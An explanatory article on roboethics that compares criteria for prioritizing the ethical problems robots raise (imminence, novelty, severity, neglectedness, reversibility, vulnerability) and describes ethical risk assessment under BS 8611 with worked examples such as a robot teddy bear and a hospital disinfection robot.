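# Roboethics: which problems raised by robots should be addressed first, and on what grounds

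## What is roboethics, and what does it mean to address one problem first?

Roboethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people design, make, sell, regulate and use robots. Robots can injure workers, film passers-by, select targets in war and eliminate jobs, and people can come to depend on robot companions. Some writers add a more speculative problem, which is that people might one day owe something to the robots themselves. People who work on these problems have limited time and money, and legislatures pass few laws on any one technology in a given year. Both therefore have to decide which problems deserve attention first and what justifies that order.

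### What counts as a robot

In its standard vocabulary for robotics, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism, with powered moving parts and a degree of autonomy, that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means only that the machine carries out its task based on what it senses, without a person steering each movement.

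The statistics use two narrower terms, industrial robot and service robot. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, follows ISO in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In practice this is usually a jointed arm that a factory can switch from welding to stacking boxes. A service robot is one in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", such as a hospital delivery cart or a household floor cleaner.

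Software alone, such as a chatbot or a credit-scoring program, may do serious harm, but it is not a robot because it doesn't move anything. A driverless taxi is a robot under the general definition, though it has no arm and isn't an industrial robot. Teleoperated machines, which a person controls from a distance, usually through the machine's cameras, are harder to classify. If the operator makes every movement, the machine has little more autonomy than a crane, but many real systems fall between that and full autonomy. In California in the third quarter of 2026, remote staff at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, stepped in to help its cars 161,824 times, or about 4.9 times per thousand miles, according to regulators' data analyzed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

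### Robots in use in late 2026

Consumer robots far outsell professional service robots. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, most of them domestic machines for the mass market, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). They sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of which move goods around warehouses and similar sites. Hospitals and clinics are a smaller but fast-growing market. Suppliers sold 8,400 surgical robots, 57 percent more than the year before. IFR drew these numbers from a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

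Industrial robots have been around far longer, and for these IFR can estimate how many are running as well as how many are new. About 5 million worked in factories in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to IFR's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59 percent of them in China.

Humanoids, which get most of the press, are scarce by comparison. IFR put 2025 sales of full-size models (taller than 140 centimeters) for commercial and professional work at about 7,000, roughly one for every 85 new industrial robots. This figure does not measure how many humanoids are in private homes. Most of their uses are still specialized and often need a human teleoperator, and IFR names unfinished safety standards, high costs and a weak business case among the obstacles. Euronews' *Five million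 robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) described a widening gap between the practical machines and the ones in the headlines, and cited Boston Dynamics' decision to shelve a stock listing.

Driverless taxis, by contrast, have become ordinary in some places. Waymo operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to Hubbard. Chinese companies also run driverless fleets.

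### What a body adds to the ethics of software

Roboethics inherits much of its subject matter from computer ethics and information ethics. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) noted that it shares many sensitive areas with those fields, and they adopted the fields' four standard headings of privacy, accuracy, property and access. For example, a robot that stores video of a living room raises the same questions about who may see the recording as any other networked camera.

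Because robots move, their errors can injure people directly, whereas a program's wrong answer usually endangers someone's body only after a person acts on it. A broken wrist can't be undone the way a corrupted database can be restored from a backup. Robots also endanger many people who never chose to use them, such as pedestrians who step in front of driverless taxis. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard had comparable data. The regulator counts any contact, so the figure is a poor measure of injuries, but it shows how routinely machines in shared spaces touch other people and their property.

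A moving machine also has to sense its surroundings to move. A robot that cleans a bedroom needs some picture of the bedroom, whereas a phone's camera can stay in a pocket. Veruggio and Operto listed emotional bonds toward machines among the problems roboethics would have to face, and a robot that turns toward a person who speaks to it seems well placed to create them. The difference from software is one of degree, since people grow attached to chatbots too. Having a body does not always make a machine's harms worse, because a biased lending program can reach a million applicants while a badly built robot is in only a dozen kitchens.

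### Three subjects with one name

The phrase "robot ethics" covers three subjects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a company sends small wheeled robots along city sidewalks to deliver meals. Roboethics in the strict sense is about how people should act when they use robots, including whether the company should put them on crowded streets at all, what they may record, and who pays when one trips a pedestrian. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose own choices take ethical considerations into account. It covers how engineers should make the robot choose when it comes up behind a slow walker and the food is getting cold. The third subject is moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake. It matters if a teenager kicks the robot over and we want to know whether he has wronged the robot or only its owner.

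The boundaries leak a little. A decision to give a robot ethical rules is itself a decision by people, so roboethics has something to say about whether machine ethics is a good idea. (The designs themselves, and what they can do, are a technical subject of their own.)

How seriously someone takes each subject depends a good deal on what they think a robot is. Veruggio and Operto recorded four views that were current in 2006. The first is that robots are only machines, which makes roboethics a kind of engineering ethics. The theologian José María Galván held that technology is part of what sets human beings apart from animals, so robots inherently have an ethical dimension. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that an artificial agent can count as a moral agent if it can perform actions for good or evil, even if it has no mind. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on artificial intelligence, expected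 robots to surpass people morally as well as intellectually. Someone who agrees with Floridi has reason to apply machine ethics to the machines already on the market. The question of how people should treat robots will eventually become pressing if Hall is right, but it does not arise if robots are only machines.

### From Sanremo to the Roadmap

Veruggio coined the word "roboethics", which was officially introduced at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held by the School of Robotics in Sanremo, Italy, in early 2004. Galván had already spoken on "techno-ethics" at a major robotics conference in 2002, and the robotics society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, set up a technical committee on roboethics in 2004. In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network, EURON, agreed to fund a workshop to map the field. The participants met in Genoa from February 27 to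 March 3, 2006. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the resulting document, which reached release 1.1 that July.

Veruggio (2006) wrote in the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* that dramatic events or public alarm had forced nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists to face the ethics of their work. Roboticists wanted to start earlier and avoid discovering their ethical commitments "only under the pressure of grievous events". The roadmap divides the field into eight areas of application and sets out benefits, problems and recommendations for each.

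| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | Artificial minds and artificial bodies |
| Advanced production systems | Industrial robots |
| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Indoor service robots, robotics built into surroundings |
| Network robotics | Robots linked through the internet |
| Outdoor robotics | Machines for land, sea, air and space |
| Health care and quality of life | Surgical robots, assistive devices, bio-robotics |
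| Military robotics | Intelligent weapons, robot soldiers, enhanced humans |
| Edutainment | Educational kits, toys, entertainment, robotic art |

The taxonomy sorts robots by where they are used, so a single problem can appear in many of its categories. Loss of privacy, for example, is a concern with robots in homes and hospitals as much as with toys. Veruggio called the taxonomy preliminary and incomplete, and said it was not a declaration of principles. Still, he and his colleagues set some priorities. They looked only ten years ahead, considered the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users rather than the robot's own "artificial ethics", and singled out military uses, terrorism and bodily implants as urgent enough to need separate investigation.

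Other roboticists might have chosen differently. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, whom Veruggio and Operto cite, found three attitudes in the profession. Some roboticists regarded their work as purely technical and saw no moral responsibility in it. Others asked whether a particular use was good or bad by the usual standards of their society, such as whether it helped elderly people. A third group worried about global questions, such as whether rich countries should develop robotics differently so that poorer ones benefit more. Even a complete list of application areas seems unlikely to settle what these roboticists should work on next.

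### Meanings of "first"

People who want safety, weapons or privacy to come first may mean different things by "first." A foundation with one grant to give is deciding where to direct research, so it has to consider both the size of a problem and what another year of study would find out. It can reasonably rank a grave problem low if the remedy is already well understood. A parliament has to decide which conduct to regulate by law, so it needs a rule that inspectors can check and courts can apply, and some reason to think that companies will not behave well without one.

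Inside a design team, "first" mostly means earliest in time. Engineers do well to begin with the choices that are expensive to reverse, such as how heavy the machine is, how strong its motors are and which sensors it carries. The wording of a warning in the user manual can wait until the month before launch, even if the warning is important.

A problem can also come first because others depend on it. If a robot keeps no record of what it sensed and did, investigators may be unable to establish why it struck someone, and people arguing about blame will lack the facts to settle it. Such logs are needed early because other questions depend on them, not for their own sake. Veruggio and his colleagues made a claim of this type about their whole field. They wrote that unless roboethics takes root in society, the premises for putting an artificial ethics into robots' control systems will be missing.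 They called this "absolutely clear" and did not argue for it. The claim seems right insofar as somebody has to decide which values engineers should build in, but too strong if it means that no engineer can usefully start until the public debate is over.

Finally, "first" can refer to precedence within a single decision, when two values both matter but the situation does not allow both. This kind of precedence does not set the order in which problems should be worked on. Someone can hold that a person's life outweighs her privacy in an emergency without taking a position on which of the two values scholars should study next, or which a legislature should take up this session.

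Problems compete only when work on them requires the same scarce resources. A lawyer drafting liability rules takes no time away from an engineer padding a robot's arm. A single ranking for everyone is therefore probably the wrong goal, and a proposed order is much easier to assess when it is clear who is supposed to follow it.

A home robot watches over an elderly woman who lives alone. She falls in the bathroom, and the robot can send pictures to the ambulance service. Most people would accept that her safety outranks her privacy here, especially if she had agreed to this beforehand. But the robot's designers had to deal with privacy first. Before they could write any emergency routine, they had to choose between an ordinary camera and a depth sensor that registers shapes without faces, and decide whether images would ever leave the house. They cannot easily replace the sensor once thousands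 of the robots are in use. A research funder might give neither problem priority and instead pay for a study of whether the woman's family visits less often now that a robot watches over her.

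## What criteria have been proposed for ranking the problems?

ETHICBOTS, a European research project that ran from 2005 to 2008, made an early attempt to sort the ethical problems of robots by urgency. Its subject was broad. As Capurro recounts in *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), the project covered software agents, robots that share people's surroundings, and bionic devices inside the body. Its concerns ranged from human identity and discrimination to military uses that a researcher never intended. Nobody could study all of that in equal depth. The project's members planned, in a summary of their aims titled *ETHICBOTS*, to pick case studies from a survey of emerging technologies, and they judged urgency by three triage criteria: imminence, novelty and social pervasiveness. (In emergency medicine, triage means sorting patients by how soon they need treatment.)

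*Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008) contains the case studies. Precise published definitions of the three criteria are hard to find, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough to test.

### Imminence, novelty and social pervasiveness

A problem is imminent if it has already arrived or will arrive soon. Imminent problems have a claim to priority because people are about to get hurt and because the facts are easier to establish. Several writers on robots rely on this criterion without using the word "imminent". Capurro thought that everyday dealings between people and robots raised questions less ambitious in theory than those raised by the prospect of moral machines, but more important in practice. Tasioulas, in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, warned that very remote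 developments, if they come at all, can distract people from "pressing concerns in the here and now".

Ranking problems by imminence is difficult because people are bad at judging what is imminent. Capurro's survey includes a Japanese think tank's estimate that robots could fill the jobs of 3.5 million people in Japan by 2025. In that year, suppliers sold about 250,000 professional service robots worldwide. Other forecasts have held up better. Tasioulas reported that people expected driverless cars on the roads within a decade, and the cars now carry paying passengers in many American cities. *Responsible Service Robots* (2025) still describes using robots for public tasks in cities as technically and logistically challenging.

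Ranking problems by when they will arrive can put them in the wrong order even if the dates are correct, because remedies also take time. If a problem will arrive in eight years and the treaty that would prevent it takes ten to negotiate, negotiations should have started two years ago. A problem that will arrive next month may need only a week's work.

Novelty is a reason to give a problem priority because laws, professional habits and common sense developed around older problems. People roughly know what to do when a delivery van hits a cyclist, but there is no settled practice for when a manufacturer stops supporting a robot to which a child has become deeply attached. However, new problems are not necessarily more harmful than old ones. A factory arm can crush a worker in much the same way as older machinery did, and the familiarity of the accident does not make the injury less serious.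 Scholars also have their own reason to favor new problems, since it is easier to publish on a new puzzle than on a missing safety guard.

Social pervasiveness measures how many people a problem affects and how much of their lives it touches. A minor loss of privacy in thirty million homes may matter more in total than a serious one in a single laboratory. Sales figures alone can understate the importance of surgical robots, which consumer robots outsell by about 4,000 to one. One surgical robot may operate on hundreds of patients a year, each of them unconscious and at some risk of death, whereas a robot floor cleaner poses little physical danger to people.

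### Severity and likelihood

The ETICA project, which ran from April 2009 to May 2011, covered emerging information and communication technologies in general. Its researchers read government and funding plans and research institutions' publications to find technologies likely to matter within 10 to 15 years. They found more than 100 and condensed them into 11, including robotics, according to Stahl, in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*. They then searched the computer-ethics literature from 2003 onward for problems with each. Partners assessed the results from the standpoints of law, gender, technology assessment and the ethics of European institutions, and an expert workshop discussed the separate assessments.

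CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the account of ETICA in the EU's database of research projects, gives severity and likelihood as the criteria. The reasoning is familiar from insurance. A terrible harm that will almost never happen may deserve less effort than a moderate one that happens every day, so neither criterion is much use alone. (How engineers turn the two into scores for a particular machine is a separate matter.)

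Capurro and Michael Nagenborg, who had both worked on the ETHICBOTS case studies, carried out the assessment based on European institutions. They looked for possible conflicts between each technology and the values expressed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the opinions of European and national ethics committees, and other official documents. They rated robotics as very likely to raise issues of human dignity. The project's overall ranking, reported by Stahl, looks rather different from the dignity ratings.

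| Place in ETICA's ranking | Technologies | Likelihood of raising issues of dignity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambient intelligence (computing built into surroundings) | Very high |
| 2 | Augmented and virtual reality | High |
| 3 | Future internet | Not listed |
| 4 | Robotics, artificial intelligence, affective computing (systems that respond to emotion) | Very high for robotics, high for the others |
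| 5 | Neuroelectronics, bioelectronics, human-machine symbiosis | High for bioelectronics, very high for the others |
| 6 | Cloud computing | Not listed |
| 7 | Quantum computing | Not listed |

Robotics shares fourth place even though its dignity rating is higher than that of augmented and virtual reality, which came second. This is partly because dignity was one consideration among many, and partly because, by Stahl's account, the workshop ranked technologies by how likely they were to come into existence and to raise ethical debate. Neither criterion measures severity. Debate is a poor substitute for it, because people argue most about what is vivid or politically divisive, and a quiet harm can be large. The dignity ratings don't measure severity either. They estimate how likely a conflict with official European values is, not how many people would suffer from it or how badly.

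The ranking also doesn't put individual problems in order, so someone who learns that robotics came fourth still doesn't know whether to work on injuries or on privacy. Because the method started from published work, it was weakest where scholars had written least. CORDIS reports that the researchers found almost no relevant articles on quantum computing or bioelectronics, and therefore almost no ethical issues in those fields. The choice of experts also mattered. Stahl and Flick found substantial differences between the issues that ETICA's specialists listed and those that workshop participants identified.

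Research projects seeking EU money had to fill in an ethics checklist, which was followed by a review. Stahl sorted ETICA's issues by whether this process would pick them up. Established issues such as privacy and data protection recurred across the technologies. Others were less obvious and not yet regulated, including responsibility, the possibility of persuasion or coercion, and shifts in power. This approach gives priority to problems that existing institutions are likely to miss, whether or not they are new. It improves on ranking by novelty alone because it seems closer to the reason novelty matters. According to CORDIS, older moral concepts still applied to the new technologies to a large extent, though some needed reworking, so novelty may be rarer than it looks.

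### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

A funder has a further difficulty, which is that other people are already working on some of these problems. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, has a standard way of dealing with this. Its members compare problems by scale (how much good a full solution would do), neglectedness (how little effort the problem already receives) and tractability (how much progress additional effort would bring). The grantmaker Open Philanthropy popularized the three tests. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a version in which they multiply, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted it:

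(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources) = good done ÷ extra unit of resources

The three factors on the left are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate quantities cancel, leaving the good that one more dollar or hour would do. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars is a large proportional increase for a field that has two million and a tiny one for a field that has half a billion.

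The amount already spent on a problem can greatly affect how much good additional money would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eliminating injuries from robots would do 1,000 units of good and eliminating harmful dependence on robot companions would do 100. Suppose also that the world spends $500 million a year on injuries and $2 million on dependence, and that doubling the spending on either problem would solve a tenth of it. An extra million dollars would then do 1,000 × 0.1 × 1/500 = 0.2 units of good if spent on injuries and 100 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 5 units if spent on dependence, which is 25 times as much even though dependence is a tenth the size of the injury problem.

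But people may have neglected a problem because nothing can be done about it, or because it isn't much of a problem. Tractability is supposed to account for the first case and scale for the second, but both are guesses in a field with little data, and multiplying them compounds the errors. The formula also estimates the effect of small additions to existing effort, but if a useful study of dependence has to follow families for ten years and costs $8 million, the first million may achieve nothing.

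It is also unclear what to count as attention. Manufacturers spend money on safety within their ordinary engineering budgets, which outsiders don't see, so someone who counts only academic papers could easily conclude that injuries are neglected. *Responsible Service Robots* states that the ethical and legal challenges of robots in cities have yet to receive sufficient attention in the scientific and policy literature. This claim does not cover how much work manufacturers and city governments are doing on these challenges.

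Legislatures can use the formula only loosely, because their scarce resource is time on the agenda and one good statute may solve most of a problem at once. The formula also doesn't account for who benefits, since it counts a unit of good the same whoever receives it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these estimates are hardest to make when a technology is new, which is also when they would be most useful. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories, users have formed habits, and change is slow and expensive.

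ETICA's members addressed the first half of the dilemma directly. According to CORDIS, they chose a horizon of 10 to 15 years because the technologies that will matter by then are already in early research and can be studied. They accepted that any of their predictions might be wrong and that they might have missed the most important technologies, but argued that imperfect foresight is still better than waiting for harm and then dealing with it. This is reasonable, but it supports cheap precautions better than expensive ones, because when the forecast is uncertain, an expensive remedy may address a problem that never arises.

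The second half of the dilemma depends on how fast a technology spreads. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, argues that artificial intelligence spread so quickly that ethical regulation arrived late, as a mass of rules that are hard to coordinate. Social robots by their nature spread more slowly, which leaves more time to think. Other robots can spread faster. Waymo plans to expand its fleet of driverless taxis fivefold in little more than a year, which leaves much less time between learning how the cars affect a city and finding that the city relies on them.

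Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be mistaken. This implies that irreversible problems should rank higher, even when they are uncertain. TechEthos, a later European project, lists irreversibility among the topics that apply across new technologies. Suppose a city is considering a fleet of robots that will bring either 10 units of benefit a year or 10 units of harm a year, with even odds, and the only way to find out is to use them. If the city must commit to the full fleet for ten years, it has an even chance of gaining or losing 100 units, so the expected value is zero. If it can first run a one-year trial at one percent of full size, it gains or loses only 0.1 units during the trial. It then expands if the robots are good, gaining 90 units over the other nine years, and stops if they are bad. The expected value of this plan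 is 45 units, all of it due to the city being able to stop.

The trial is this valuable only if it is informative. A small fleet may show how often robots bump into people, but not what happens when a hospital stops training nurses in a task that its robots perform. By the time anyone learns that the robots do the task badly, the nurses who knew how to do it well may have retired. Problems like this are good candidates for early work because a pilot study won't reveal them.

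Irreversibility can also be a reason to act sooner, because delay can cause permanent harm too. Tasioulas cites an estimate that driverless cars could reduce road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year, by up to 90 percent. Even if the true reduction is much smaller, people will die because regulators waited.

### Dependence order

Dependence order puts prerequisites, such as a robot's logs, ahead of the work that relies on them. No single person invented it. ETICA's members used it in their recommendations to policy makers, where they called a public collection of theories, methods and good practice in computer ethics "a necessary condition" for good practice to become widely shared. Tasioulas suggests another kind of dependence when he writes that laws on robots would arguably work much less well without an ethical culture to sustain them. In an abstract that Capurro reprints,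 Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that anyone deciding who should answer for a learning robot's damage has to consider how far people can predict and explain its behavior, which means that some technical questions come before some legal ones.

The value of a prerequisite comes entirely from what it makes possible. If hardly anyone would use the shared collection, the fact that it comes first is no reason to fund it. People also tend to exaggerate how much depends on their own subject. A factory can put a fence around a robot arm without a theory of harm, though philosophers may feel that such a theory has to come before rules on robot safety. Some tasks also depend on each other. Culture supports law, as Tasioulas says, but law also shapes culture, so neither has to wait for the other. One way to test whether a task must wait is to ask what would go wrong if people did it now.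 Often they would do it somewhat worse and have to revise it, which may be better than not starting.

### People who cannot protect themselves

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities toward those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices. Applied to robots, his argument implies that problems affecting such people should rank higher than the number of people affected would suggest. Toddlers and people with advanced dementia, for example, cannot refuse to buy a robot, complain about it, sue the company or vote for stricter rules, as most adults can.

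A case in Capurro's survey shows why. Hiroshi Kobayashi of the Tokyo University of Science built a humanlike robot called Saya. He said that humanlike machines were especially popular with small children and old people, and that children would even cry when a robot scolded them. He also said that the robot had no intelligence and was "just a tool". An adult who knows this can discount the scolding, but the children were in no position to do so, and they did not choose to spend time with the machine.

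But vulnerability depends on circumstances as much as on age. Anyone under anesthesia for robotic surgery is helpless, while many 85-year-olds can decide for themselves whether they want a robot in the house. A policy that puts "the elderly" first as a group can override the decisions of the people it was supposed to protect. It may also miss large harms to people who look capable of defending themselves, such as warehouse workers who could in theory quit.

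### Sorting problems without ranking them

Many lists of ethical issues in robotics classify the issues without ranking them, though readers can easily mistake their order for a ranking. Tasioulas groups the moral questions about robots and artificial intelligence under five headings: functionality, inherent significance, rights and responsibilities, side-effects, and threats. The initials spell FIRST, but he does not claim that functionality must be settled before threats.

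Functionality, as he defines it, requires a robot to achieve a worthwhile goal reliably, without wasting resources or violating moral norms. A robot that bathes hospital patients might meet all these requirements and still raise a question of inherent significance, which is whether it matters in itself that a person does the bathing. The question of who is responsible if the robot scalds a patient falls under rights and responsibilities. Lost nursing jobs would be a side-effect, and a hacker taking over the robot would be a threat.

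The headings help readers notice what a ranking has left out. For example, someone who thinks only about accidents may never ask whether a person should be doing the job. But the headings don't show whether that question is more urgent than the risk of hacking. Tasioulas gives most of his space to functionality because it is central, and to inherent significance because people tend to neglect it. Both are reasons for priority, but neither comes from the classification.

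### Where the criteria conflict

Novelty and severity often produce opposite rankings. Injuries from factory robot arms are a severe but old problem, while attachment to robot companions is new and, for most people, probably milder. Stahl's distinction helps here, since the ranking should depend on how much harm existing rules leave unaddressed. If inspectors already prevent most factory injuries, the remaining ones may be a smaller problem than their severity suggests. If the rules aren't enforced, factory injuries should come first despite being an old problem. A philosopher may still sensibly choose to study companions, because preventing factory injuries would then depend more on inspectors than on new theory.

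Ranking problems by pervasiveness tends to give a different order from ranking them by neglectedness, because problems that affect millions of people usually get noticed. Concern for the vulnerable can also conflict with scale when the people at greatest risk are few.

The conflict between imminence and reversibility is harder to resolve. Suppose a city has the staff to deal with only one problem this year. Next month a company will start running delivery robots that are too wide for people in wheelchairs to get past. The city's planners are about to approve a thirty-year road scheme that gives driverless taxis their own lanes and cuts some neighborhoods off from the shops on the other side. The obstruction will come sooner, but the company could fix it in a few weeks by changing the robots' routes. The roads won't do any harm for years, but by then they will be very expensive to move.

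Imminence can mean how soon the harm arrives, which puts the delivery robots first, or how soon the last chance to prevent the harm cheaply runs out, which puts the road scheme first. The second meaning is probably better for setting an agenda, since it accounts for how long a remedy takes and how hard a mistake is to undo. But putting the road scheme first leaves some people in wheelchairs unable to get down their own street while the staff work on it.

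## How is a ranking worked out for an actual robot?

A company designing one robot has an easier task than a city or a research funder, because it knows roughly what the robot will do and who will be near it. It can go through the possible harms one at a time. The usual procedure is ethical risk assessment, which is structured like an engineer's safety assessment but also covers harms such as deception and loss of privacy. It judges harms mostly by their severity and likelihood, two of the criteria researchers have proposed for comparing whole technologies.

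### British Standard 8611

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a guide to the procedure, BS 8611, in April 2016 and replaced it with a new edition in March 2023. The original, *Robots and robotic devices* (BSI, 2016), is almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics, according to *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). The 2016 edition defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment, and an ethical hazard as a possible source of such harm.

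The 2016 edition describes 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Deception, addiction to a robot and loss of employment are in the societal group. For each hazard, the guide gives the resulting risk, a suggested remedy and a way to check that the remedy works. The new edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), revised a table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks. It treats physical hazards as ethical hazards too, but leaves the details of safety engineering to other standards.

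BS 8611 is guidance, not a code of practice, so it does not require companies to assess anything. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, urged robotics companies to assess every new product, act on what they find and ideally publish the results.

### From a list of hazards to a remedy

The assessors begin by listing hazards. The standard gives them a starting list, but Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, point out that it doesn't describe a process for finding hazards that aren't on it. They adapted a process from safety engineering, in which a group applies fixed guide words such as "more", "late", "opposite" and "never" to each thing a machine does. If a robot reminds someone to take her pills, for example, the group applies "late" by asking what happens when the reminder comes an hour after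 she expected it.

Menon and colleagues tried this with five university researchers and then with 13 students, aged 13 to 17, at a girls' school. Both groups considered a robot that gives medication reminders, offers to call a relative when it detects loneliness, and suggests stretching exercises to someone who hasn't moved for a while. Most of the hazards they found were versions of ones in BS 8611, but three were new:

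- The user may begin to doubt her own feelings because the robot keeps prompting her to socialize.
- She may lose touch with her own culture if it values stillness and the robot treats sitting still as a problem.
- She may come to think of company mainly as a cure for something being wrong.

The students were quicker than the researchers to notice the conflict with cultures that value stillness or silence. Both groups were small, and neither had time to use all the guide words. The workshops are therefore good evidence that the standard's list is incomplete, but they can't show how much is missing.

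The next step is to name who is exposed to each hazard. This usually includes people besides the owner, such as visiting grandchildren or a cleaner whom the robot films at work. BS 8611 advises assessors to review the hazards with the people, and even the animals, that the robot may affect. Exposure also changes the size of a risk. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) divides the risk from a mobile robot into four parts: how severe the injury would be, how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the event is, and whether someone could avoid or limit the damage. A slow robot is more dangerous to a man with a walking frame than to a healthy adult, because he may not be able to step out of its way.

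The assessors then rate severity and likelihood. The standard is not much help with this because it combines the two, defining ethical risk as a probability that arises from the "frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard". It does offer the rule of thumb that a robot should pose no more risk in performing a task than a person would.

Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the design, and add safeguards only if they can't. They then assess the robot again, because a remedy may fail or create a new danger. They also need to repeat the assessment when the robot gets new users or sells in much larger numbers.

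### A teddy bear, a plush toy and a hospital robot

The best-known example is a fictional robot teddy bear. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) imagined a bear that crawls, recognizes its owner's face, tells stories and holds conversations through an internet connection. Its childminder function lets parents watch, listen and speak through the bear remotely. They found 13 hazards and rated four high, eight medium and one low.

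| Hazard | Level | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Parents come to rely on the childminder function | High | Remove the function |
| Child can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Announce the mode, and use the parents' own voices |
| Hackers gain access to sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| No record exists of what the bear did before an accident | High | Secure data logger inside the bear |
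| Child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| Someone trips over the bear | Medium | Audible crawling sound |
| Battery overheats or catches fire | Medium | Lower-risk rechargeable batteries |
| Child finds the bear frighteningly lifelike | Low | Cartoon voice, early trials with children |

The most drastic recommendation was to drop the childminder function altogether. The function is a selling point, so a company that only asked how to make each feature safer might not have reached this conclusion. Other remedies were small additions, such as having the bear say that it "needs to sleep now" when a child has played for too long.

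Two of the remedies conflict. To protect privacy, the company should delete the child's personal data as soon as the bear has used it, but accident investigators need a record of what the bear did. Winfield and Winkle proposed a logger that keeps only the last few hours of data and stores it only inside the bear. This is a sensible compromise, though the log would be useless to investigators if the parents noticed a psychological harm weeks later.

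The assessment doesn't produce much of a ranking, since eight of the 13 hazards, including a stumble and a battery fire, tie at medium. They tie because Winfield and Winkle described the levels as estimates of how likely each harm was and did not rate severity separately. Severity still influenced the result informally. They rejected the childminder function because both the risk and its consequences were so great, but the "high" rating doesn't show how much each contributed.

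Winfield and colleagues later applied the method to a real product, Purrble, a plush animal that helps children calm down. It vibrates with a fast heartbeat when it is "anxious", and the heartbeat slows as the child strokes it. It is barely a robot, since vibration is its only movement. Its program is little more than a counter that adds a point for a touch on the back and subtracts 20 if someone turns the toy upside down. Purrble has no network connection and stores no data, so the assessors found no privacy or security risks.

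They did find that the fur wasn't washable, which matters for a toy that children share in classrooms. They also found that a child who depends on Purrble might become more anxious when its batteries die or another child has it, which is the opposite of the toy's purpose. Another hazard, that the toy might disturb relationships within a family, was rated "L/M/H", which covers the whole scale. That rating was probably accurate, since the effect would differ between a calm household and one with a newly fostered child, but it couldn't be used to rank the hazard against others.

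The method has also been useful for a working robot. McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, studied the introduction of a robot to the radiology department of a European hospital. They first used an ethics canvas, a worksheet for thinking about who a technology affects. With it they identified 49 ways the robot was likely to affect stakeholders, 11 ways its failure or misuse could affect the service, and eight remedies. They then carried out the assessment based on BS 8611, in which they identified nine risks they considered highly likely and eight more remedies. The team had already been thinking about the robot for some time when they turned to BS 8611, so these results don't show that it is the better tool.

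### A home robot scored under different rules

Unlike these assessments, many safety assessments multiply ratings to get a score, and a design team that wants to rank problems is likely to try the same. For example, a team might be designing a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera that fetches things for an older man who lives alone. The team rates each of five problems from 1 to 5 for severity, from 1 to 5 for likelihood, and from 1 to 3 for how neglected it is, then multiplies the three ratings. All the numbers are illustrative, and a real team would start from injury records where it could get them.

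| Problem | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Neglectedness | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Leaked camera footage | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Unclear liability | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Emotional dependence | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| The robot's own moral status | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

If the team multiplies severity by likelihood, privacy comes first, with 12 points for leaked footage against 10 for injury. If the team gives safety lexical priority, meaning that it must deal with safety before considering any other value, injury comes first whatever the other scores are. If the team includes neglectedness in the scores, emotional dependence leads with 27 points against 24 for footage, and injury drops to last place, behind the robot's own moral status.

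The team's three rules each put a different problem first, even though the facts were the same. The scores can't show which rule is right, because that depends on what the ranking is for. Neglectedness makes sense for a funder choosing a research topic, but a manufacturer can't excuse a dangerous robot arm by saying that plenty of other people work on arm safety.

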